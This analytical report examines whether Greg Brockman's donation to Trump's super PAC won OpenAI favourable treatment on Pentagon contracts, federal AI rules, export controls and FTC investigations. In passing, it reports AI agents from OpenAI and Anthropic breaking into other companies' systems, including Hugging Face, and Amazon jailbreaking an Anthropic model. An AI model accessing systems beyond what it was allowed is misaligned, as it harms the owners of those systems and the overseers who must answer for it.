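The classified deal is the only contract that the donation might do much to explain. Anthropic lost its place because of a dispute over terms, and OpenAI could step in because it accepted "all lawful purposes." But a contract dispute would normally end with the Pentagon buying from another company, and this one ended with a government-wide ban. Lin's ruling is the best evidence that officials considered politics, but she found that they punished criticism, which doesn't show that they also rewarded Brockman's donation.

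In an internal message that leaked in early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and Brockman had. He later apologized for the message's tone. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, and he offered no evidence of what officials had considered. Still, an administration that punishes critics may also favor donors, and the Brockmans' gift had been public for nearly two months when officials chose between the two companies.

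The unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract could help show whether officials favored the company over Anthropic. The contract's amendment of 27 February has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the whole section before releasing the document to The Intercept. If that section gives OpenAI the kind of control that officials refused Anthropic, the case for favoritism becomes much stronger. If it only repeats existing Pentagon rules, OpenAI got the deal by accepting terms that Anthropic would not. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

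## Federal rules for advanced models

OpenAI must follow federal rules on how it develops and releases its models, whereas it can decline a government contract. In September 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made companies like OpenAI report regularly on their most powerful models. The Trump administration dropped the proposal in December 2025, less than three months after the Brockmans' gift. By June 2026, the administration was deciding which companies could use OpenAI's newest model.

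### The reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, published the proposal on 11 September 2024. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a US company or person would have had to report if they did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations
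- acquire, develop or come to possess a computing cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of that speed it would take about a month. The two thresholds therefore covered companies training the very largest models and companies with the machines to do so fairly quickly. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded them, and wrote that "all or virtually all models in use" at the time were below the training threshold.

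Each company would have emailed BIS four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, to list what it planned to do in the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- the company's training plans, and how it protected training from sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how the company protected them
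- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

BIS particularly wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit weaknesses in software, or copy itself. A company that no longer met either threshold would have had to confirm this to BIS every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

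The reports would have been confidential. BIS would have learned a good deal about unreleased models, but the rule gave it no power to approve or delay them.

Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that the armed forces would come to depend on equipment that uses these models, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to use this power. BIS had already sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the rule would have made such surveys routine.

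Republicans and the industry saw this use of the Defense Production Act as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule, but its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly.

### What trade groups asked for

Two large trade groups submitted comments on the last day BIS accepted them, and neither asked it to withdraw the rule. In a letter signed by its policy chief, Paul Lekas, the Software & Information Industry Association asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly (SIIA (2024)). It wanted BIS to collect less data, keep it in an isolated system and say whether the public could obtain it under freedom-of-information law. It also wanted BIS to let companies explain their safety practices in their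 own words.

 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only, and argued that BIS had underestimated the work involved.

The cost of the reports alone does not explain a $25 million donation. BIS expected them to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. At $500 an hour, that would cost a company about $170,000 a year. Even at ten times that cost, the Brockmans' gift would have paid for about 15 years of one company's reports. A company might still dislike the rule because it would show officials its unreleased models and invite stricter regulation later.

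### The Lever's case

In September 2026 the investigative news site The Lever published an article by Freddy Brewster linking the rule's end to donations from the AI industry. According to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), Brewster used documents reviewed by The Lever to describe "a pressure campaign" by AI companies that now say they always welcomed federal regulation. The two trade-group letters show milder pressure, since both groups offered to help BIS make the rule workable.

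OpenAI's position is less clear. In *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, a summary of The Lever's findings, Rashid (2026) wrote that companies such as OpenAI "balked" at the rule, but he did not quote an objection from OpenAI. The company's March 2025 requests to the White House did not include dropping the rule. Trump had already revoked the Biden order behind the rule, so OpenAI had little need to ask.

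The table sets the donations The Lever listed beside the main federal decisions.

| Date | Donations to MAGA Inc. | Federal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Altman | Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| February and March 2025 | $6 million or $9 million from Andreessen and Horowitz | None on this rule |
| May 2025 | None listed | The Commerce Department announces the end of the diffusion rule |
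| June 2025 | $5 million from Musk | None on this rule |
| September 2025 | $25 million from the Brockmans | The White House asks which federal rules hinder AI |
| December 2025 | None listed | The reporting rule leaves the regulatory agenda |

The summaries differ on how much Andreessen and Horowitz gave. Rashid says they gave $500,000 each in February and another $5 million in March, while Raw Story puts their combined gifts at $9 million. The lower total fits better with the $3 million that Schouten reported for Andreessen alone in the first half of 2025.

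### What the gift could have added

Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, and did so in January 2025, almost eight months before the Brockmans' gift. The Commerce Department could in theory have continued with the rule, because the Defense Production Act was still in force and an older executive order let the department use it. But the president had withdrawn the instruction to write the rule. A proposed rule isn't binding until the agency makes it final, so the rule's removal in December did not relieve OpenAI of any duty.

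The three-month gap is also weak evidence because AI donors gave to MAGA Inc. in January, February, March, June and September. The rule could have disappeared in almost any month of 2025 and still followed a large donation by three months or less. Agencies also normally publish their agendas of planned rules only twice a year, so the December agenda may reflect a decision that officials made much earlier.

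The administration was removing other AI rules too. The diffusion rule, which it abandoned in May, would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. On 26 September, two weeks after the gift, the White House invited the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Comments were due by 27 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025). The reporting rule was an obvious candidate for removal in this kind of review.

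At most, the gift might have made officials more willing to remove the proposal instead of leaving it dormant. That would have helped OpenAI, because a later official who wanted mandatory reports would probably have needed a new proposal. But it would have been a small favor, since Trump had no evident reason to want the rule back in 2025 and California's SB 53 requires some of the same information. The Lever's timeline gets the order of events right, but it does not show that the Brockmans' money changed the outcome.

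### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

The administration began to want more information about advanced models in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at cybersecurity also made it a serious hacking risk. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* attributes the White House's change to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also notes that Sacks, who had championed deregulation, left in late March. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took over much of his role and were more concerned about security.

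The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and updated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course, increasing oversight of AI*. The White House also drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a frontier model before its release.

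A 90-day wait could hurt companies in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, according to Lawfare. A company that took part would also release its model later than a competitor that did not.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of it and thought it "gets in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Peremptory's *Trump Killed His Own AI Safety Order at the Last Minute*. The next day, Fortune ran the headline *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* names Sacks among those who objected.

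This was the industry's clearest success on federal AI rules in 2026, and the Brockmans' donation may have contributed to the goodwill behind it. But Sacks had influence with Trump because he had worked for him, and Trump had been making the argument about China for years. The success was partial, because Trump signed a shorter version 12 days later.

### The June cybersecurity order

The order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days, a third of the time in the May draft. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) lists its main instructions:

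- Agencies had to develop the voluntary framework with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- The National Security Agency had to run a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of frontier models.
- The Treasury had 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse".

The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. As written, this was close to the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed in March 2025, but the arrangement soon changed.

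### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns about them with Bessent, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Axios reported that Amazon had found a way to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safeguards.

Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain. A company that offers a model over the internet cannot easily keep every foreigner out, which probably explains why the controls ended public access to the models for everyone. The government could therefore stop a release without a new statute or the Defense Production Act.

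Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. The government eventually approved wide releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that an agreed way of rating jailbreaks might have prevented the controls.

The reporting rule alone would not have supplied such a scale. But it would have given BIS regular test results and practice in reading them, which the industry might have found useful in June 2026.

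### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at first only about 20 government-approved partners could use it. The Next Web called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on X and wrote that the company had planned to make the model generally available that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

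On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. By then Altman had called the talks "a very productive process" on CNBC. He had good reason to sound pleased in public, since he would need the same officials' cooperation for the next model.

The delay lasted at least 12 days. OpenAI takes in about $427 million in 12 days at its late-2025 rate. If the company lost 6% of that to the delay, the loss roughly equaled what the Brockmans had given to MAGA Inc.

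OpenAI had followed the voluntary procedure, but it had just seen the government block Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer and that the system was voluntary "in name only". The government might have had sound security reasons for both decisions, as the think tank concedes about Mythos, but a company that expects export controls if it refuses a request is not really free to refuse.

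### Why executives wanted written rules

Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico in June that this kind of control was doing more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The Next Web reported that one called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas, who had asked for a lighter version of Biden's reporting rule in 2024, now saw "a real need for a formal process".

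Their complaint makes sense from a company's point of view. Under the Biden proposal, OpenAI would have known the threshold, the deadlines and the subjects of the questions, and it could have released a model while BIS was still reading its answers. In June 2026 it knew none of these things in advance, and officials could hold up the release. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser at the Commerce Department, described the new approach as "almost vibes-based" and close to a moratorium on new releases. He blamed a lack of preparation, because officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired people to assess them.

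Biden's reporting rule, as written, was much less intrusive than what OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6. The executives did have an interest in making the Biden proposals look mild in hindsight, and Biden's officials might have tightened their rules when models became more dangerous.

Companies were also reluctant to complain. A policy adviser who works with major AI developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells" because they feared that lobbying too hard would bring export controls or other retaliation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported that without clear rules, companies could end up dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy.

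This kind of system makes access more valuable. If a few officials decide case by case when a company may release a model, the company needs them to take its calls and trust its assurances, whereas its lawyers could read a published rule. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Masnick (2026) argues that Trump's technology donors always wanted access and power more than light regulation. He was writing about Andreessen and Horowitz, who had complained in 2024 that Biden would not meet them. The argument might apply to Brockman too, but it rests on what the two investors said about themselves.

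OpenAI had other ways to reach officials. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, was due to join the company on 6 July as head of strategic futures. He said in June that the government had "100 percent legitimate" concerns but was probably overreacting. In a negotiation over a model, someone who knows the officials and their reasoning may be more useful than a donation to a super PAC.

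The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it and to develop the review process openly (ARI (2026)). Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not check whether officials were holding OpenAI to the same standard as its competitors.

### The agreement of 29 September 2026

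In mid-September Trump rejected calls for new AI guardrails, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). About two weeks later, he signed a safety agreement at the White House with Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and five other technology executives: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

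The companies agreed to four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Under the terms in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and in a Reuters story, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), each company would:

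- put "robust internal controls" on its AI systems
- work to ensure that its AI tools do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways
- hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work and the systems behave as their designers intended
- set up a committee of its board to review reports from internal and external auditors.

The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, though Trump described it as "morally binding". He said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee the companies, and that he would name an official to oversee the agreement. The text suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Until then, the frontier-safety laws in California and Illinois are stronger, because companies cannot drop out of them.

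A public promise can still have some effect. Directors who receive an auditor's warning cannot easily later claim they knew nothing, and customers or investors may accuse a company of misleading them if it quietly drops the audits. But Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

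The agreement placed little burden on the companies and was useful to Trump. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. These events explain the agreement without the gift. Amodei, who was not a known donor to MAGA Inc., signed the same text as Brockman.

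The September agreement was not quite what OpenAI was asking for by then, either. In June the company had published its own proposal for federal rules on frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of state laws far more fully than the testing methods, risk thresholds and assessors the system would need. In the fall the company publicly supported enforceable national rules that vary with a model's abilities and risks, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Reuters report relayed by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. The agreement contains neither preemption nor enforceable rules, but it left OpenAI free of new legal duties, which was closer to the company's position at the time of the gift.

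### Whether OpenAI was spared

The Brockmans' donation did not protect OpenAI from intervention. Nine months later, the Trump administration had the company hold back its most important product, even though OpenAI had access to Trump at the time. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both sat with Trump at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, nine days before OpenAI announced the product's limited launch.

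OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic. Officials made a request to OpenAI before its model launched and cleared the model within two weeks, but they used compulsory controls against Anthropic and left the public unable to use its models. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic" and warned about the position of "politically unfavored actors" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)).

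The donation is only one possible reason for the difference. Amazon had reported a specific weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, while OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and accepted their terms. Anthropic was also suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. A fairer comparison would be with a developer that had a model of similar ability ready for release that June but had neither given to MAGA Inc. nor quarreled with the administration. If officials had held that model back for months, there would be much stronger reason to think the Brockmans' money helped OpenAI.

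## Consumer-protection inquiries into OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened at least three inquiries that cover OpenAI: an investigation in 2023, a study of companion chatbots in September 2025 and a wider investigation in 2026. The FTC announced the study one day before MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' $25 million. OpenAI did not mention the commission in its March 2025 requests to the White House, but a hostile consumer regulator could do a lot of damage to a company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

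### What the commission can do

Federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, according to the FTC's overview of its powers, revised in July 2025 (FTC, 2025). It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could call that deceptive. The FTC might also call it unfair to run AI agents that break into other companies' computers, but it would have to show that the break-ins were likely to harm consumers.

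The commission has four main ways to act:

- It can order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it has no plan to enforce any law. A company that keeps ignoring the order eventually owes a penalty for each day.
- In an investigation, it can send a "civil investigative demand" for documents, written answers or testimony. Journalists usually call these demands subpoenas.
- If it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can bring a case before its own administrative law judge or ask a federal court for an injunction.
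- It can settle. The company accepts a binding order without admitting liability, and the public has 30 days to comment before the commission decides whether to make the order final.

A company can object to a demand, but the FTC's own commissioners rule on the objection. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

Settling with the FTC can expose a company to large fines later. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, unless the company also broke a more specific law, such as the one on children's online privacy. Once an order is in force, a court can impose a penalty for each violation, and these orders normally last 20 years. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. At that rate, 471 violations would cost OpenAI as much as the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion,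 200 times the Brockmans' gift, to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

The FTC normally keeps an investigation secret until it files a complaint, and it can drop one without disclosing that it existed. A favor to a donor would therefore be easier to hide in an FTC investigation than in a published contract or executive order.

### How far the president controls it

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and the statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these.

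Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered the government to reinstate her. On 8 September 2025, four days before MAGA Inc. received the gift, Chief Justice John Roberts let Trump remove her for the time being (Fortune, 2025). Two weeks later, the full Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep her out while it considered the case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (Dwyer, 2025).

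On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the court had given the president "unbridled authority", according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

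Trump had practical control of the FTC when the Brockmans donated, and clear legal control nine months later. He can fire a commissioner for pursuing a case he dislikes or for not pursuing one he wants. Judges can reject a case the FTC brings against a company, but they have little power to make the commission bring one. Few of OpenAI's other interests depend as directly on the president's goodwill.

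### The 2023 investigation

The first known inquiry began under Lina Khan, Joe Biden's choice to lead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or had deceived people about risks of harm, "including reputational harm", according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). A chatbot can harm someone's reputation by inventing an accusation. The investigation also concerned OpenAI's collection of public data from the internet, according to Hamilton's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (2023).

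The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit was struck by how much of the demand dealt with marketing. The FTC asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about how accurate its products were, its warnings about their limitations, and any research on what consumers understood about them. The commission could use these documents to compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew.

The FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close this investigation. The agency normally keeps its investigations secret, so this one could be closed, dormant or part of the newer investigation.

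Trump's AI Action Plan made the case less threatening in July 2025, seven weeks before the gift. It directed the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation, and the OpenAI investigation was an obvious candidate. If the FTC has since dropped the case, the Action Plan would be enough to explain why.

### The study of companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots that people may treat as friends or confidants. The others were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, Snap and xAI. The commission was mainly concerned with children and teenagers. It asked the companies how they:

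- make money from the time people spend with a chatbot
- create and approve the characters that a chatbot plays
- test for harm before and after release, and reduce it
- tell users and parents about risks and about the data they collect
- enforce age limits
- use or share personal information from conversations.

All three remaining commissioners voted for the orders. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, called protecting children online a "top priority" but also wanted the United States to remain a leader in the industry. The orders were for a study, not part of an enforcement action against any of the companies (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

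The FTC may publish parts of what it learns but gave no date for a report. Its earlier study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from the orders for information in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. The answers could matter to OpenAI even without a report, because the FTC may share confidential information with other enforcement agencies under certain conditions. State attorneys general later sued OpenAI over some of the same subjects.

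MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' money the day after the FTC issued its orders on 11 September. The timing doesn't prove anything about their motive, because FTC staff must have begun drafting the orders well before that date, and the Brockmans had probably decided on such a large gift before then too. The gift came too late to stop the orders. The couple could in theory have hoped for gentler treatment afterward, but there is no public evidence that they had the FTC in mind.

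xAI's experience also gave donors little reason to expect protection, since the FTC sent it the same orders despite Musk's $5 million gift to MAGA Inc. But Musk had fallen out with Trump by then, so his case is weaker evidence of how the FTC would treat a donor on good terms with the president.

### The investigation of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Brockman had signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement at the White House the day before. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

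The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Walker. It began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These accounts can both be right if the FTC started between June and the third week of July, nine or ten months after the gift. News of the break-in therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, but it probably made it more urgent, as did OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September, to hold back its new GPT-6.1 Astra model because of poor results in safety tests.

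Ferguson, the head of the FTC, distrusted AI companies' politics as well as their products. He said they were trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI was publicly supporting enforceable national rules that fall, so he was dismissing the kind of policy it wanted.

On 14 October the commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC sought documents on:

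- security incidents
- safeguards
- marketing
- privacy policies.

The marketing material may be the most useful to the FTC's lawyers, because an internal record of an incident does not by itself show deception, but it might if the company was then telling customers that its safeguards worked. The commission also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations later.

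OpenAI did not publicly contest the demand. A spokesperson said safety "remains a top priority" and that the company would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC sent Anthropic executives demands for testimony on 26 October. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received them, but did not name the people or the companies. OpenAI was the only other company known to have received a demand for documents, so some of those people may well work there.

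### OpenAI's treatment compared with Anthropic's

| FTC action | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative demand, July 2023 | Yes | None known |
| Orders for the chatbot study, September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Investigation confirmed in September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Demand for documents, October 2026 | Yes, more than 50 pages | Yes, more than 50 pages |
| Demands for testimony, October 2026 | Not known | Yes |

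Until late October 2026, the FTC had given OpenAI at least as much attention as Anthropic. That is not strong evidence that the commission was even-handed, because OpenAI was the more obvious target for the earlier inquiries. ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot in 2023, and Anthropic does not let people under 18 use Claude, which probably explains why the commission left Anthropic out of a study about children.

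The demands for testimony are the only known sign that the FTC treated Anthropic more harshly. The agency sent them on the day Anthropic was pitching investors on one of the largest stock offerings in history. Anthropic had warned in its offering filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how its models work. The FTC confirmed only Anthropic's name that day, which may have hurt the offering even if OpenAI's executives had received identical demands.

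The Brockmans' gift may explain any difference in how the administration treated OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic had other problems with the administration, including a continuing court fight with the Pentagon. In early October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, also responded to what Curi described as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The group then told the whole industry to report and fix such incidents immediately.

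The 2026 investigation is hard to reconcile with the idea that $25 million bought OpenAI protection from the FTC. Trump could have fired Ferguson for any reason, and Ferguson was already working with the White House on AI. The commission still investigated a major donor's company, said so publicly and demanded its records. The commission was not hostile to the industry in general, since on 1 July it had asked for comment on its proposed statement on overriding some state AI laws.

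Shielding OpenAI would have been politically difficult in October, after months of news about rogue AI agents and with the midterms weeks away. But that does not explain why the FTC opened the investigation, because it did so before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in.

The gift could still influence how the investigation ends. The FTC may never have to explain its decision if it quietly closes the case against one of the two companies, whereas settling with both would require it to publish the proposed orders for comment, which would let outsiders compare the terms.

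## How commentators read the gift in January and February 2026

The press learned about the Brockmans' gift in the first two days of January 2026. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws three weeks earlier, so journalists could link the gift to a decision that AI companies had wanted. Commentators usually attributed the gift to a desire for lighter regulation. However, most of the evidence came from MAGA Inc.'s filing, which lists names, dates and amounts but not donors' reasons.

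### The first reports

MAGA Inc. filed on the night of Thursday 1 January, according to a New York Times story quoted by AlterNet. Bloomberg reported the gift the next day and presented the super PAC's $102 million as help for Republicans trying to keep control of Congress, which doesn't explain why Brockman would give the money. The same day, Schouten wrote in CNN's *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace* that people and companies "with interests before the government" had given money to Trump. AlterNet went much further and described an "apparent pay-to-play scheme", but the Times passage it quoted about the Brockmans gives only their names and the amounts.

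Working from Bloomberg's report, the AI news site The Decoder argued that OpenAI would benefit from the relaxed rules Trump had promised, and from federal regulation in place of state regulation. It added that large donors may hope for access or influence. OpenAI did have these interests, but The Decoder had no evidence that they moved Brockman. It also wrote that Brockman had not commented on his support for Trump, although he had done so on 31 December.

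SFGate called the gift a sign of Brockman's political allegiances and of OpenAI's "attempt to curry favor with the Republican administration". It said the company had an interest in light regulation and data centers, and noted that Trump's attempted cuts to green energy could slow the data centers down. Most commentators looked for favors the government had already granted, but the energy cuts show that a company may also have reason to seek goodwill when a policy is hurting it. SFGate relied on the filing and OpenAI's general exposure to federal policy, which make a motive plausible but do not show that anyone acted on it.

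Readers were already sharing the SFGate article by 12 January, and its reference to "a Thursday filing" fits 1 January. One link-sharing site's date of 5 February, which would make the article part of a later wave of criticism, therefore appears to be wrong.

NBC News' *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC* uses federal records to identify first-time megadonors. For OpenAI, it cites the White House launch of the company's data-center program, federal AI initiatives and the December order. It adds that presidents' big donors have long had business before the government, and that a nonprofit supporting Biden's agenda raised almost $41 million in 2021 without having to name its donors.

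Later in January, The Information profiled the couple and identified their interest as relief from state AI laws, which they pursued by supporting Leading the Future. Its best evidence concerned access. Besides the Saudi state dinner, the Brockmans had gone to two other White House dinners that fall and to the Honors at the Kennedy Center, which Trump had taken charge of. They dined afterward with Sylvester Stallone, an honoree. The profile says they gave Leading the Future $50 million, but according to the Brennan Center that is the amount they promised. NOTUS counted $25 million actually given in the fall.

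### Brockman's explanation

Brockman posted his explanation on X on New Year's Eve, the day before MAGA Inc. filed, and may have known that the gift was about to become public. He wrote that he and Anna had started "getting involved politically" that year, including through contributions. He said they wanted to support policies that help American companies innovate and to encourage "constructive dialogue" between officials and the industry. He also praised Trump and his administration for being willing "to engage directly with the AI community". In the passages NBC News quoted, he mentions neither MAGA Inc. nor any amount.

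Brockman and his critics agree on a good deal and mainly disagree about what the money was for. Brockman said he was supporting policies that favored AI, and he was pleased that the administration would talk to the industry. His critics said he was paying for those policies and for the chance to talk. We can't tell from his post who is right, because someone seeking a favor could have written it, and so could someone rewarding a policy he liked.

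Brockman's views on AI policy also seem to have changed. In *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor*, an article for The Verge, Field (2026) compared the post with one Brockman co-wrote in 2019. He argued then for dealing with the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, "before it is created", and in the new post he praised the administration's "growth-focused mindset". The contrast makes it harder to present the gift as the result of a long-held conviction, although people can change their minds honestly in six years and both posts favor some government involvement. NOTUS, however, reported that Brockman had advocated minimal government regulation before he became a megadonor.

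Brockman defended himself again in a February interview with Wired. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* reported that he saw himself as an apolitical technology founder who wanted government support for AI while it was unpopular. He would not discuss Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), he has also cited surveys showing public concern about AI and argued that supporting politicians who recognize AI's importance helps advance OpenAI's mission.

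This defense is consistent on AI, but a donor to MAGA Inc. cannot restrict his money to supporting Trump's AI policy. The $25 million also strengthens the president on immigration and everything else, and by late January that had become the main complaint about the gift.

### Minneapolis and the technology workers' letter

The Verge published Field's article on 26 January, more than three weeks after news of the gift came out. She wrote that people were discussing the donation again after the death of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, where federal officers had shot and killed two people during an immigration crackdown. Technology workers, including several at OpenAI, signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel all contracts with ICE and publicly condemn its actions.

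The shootings changed what the donation meant to many of OpenAI's users and staff, though they gave no new evidence of what the company wanted from Trump. In early January, users and staff could see the donation as an ordinary corporate attempt to get lighter rules, but by the end of the month they could see it as support for a government whose officers were killing people in an American city.

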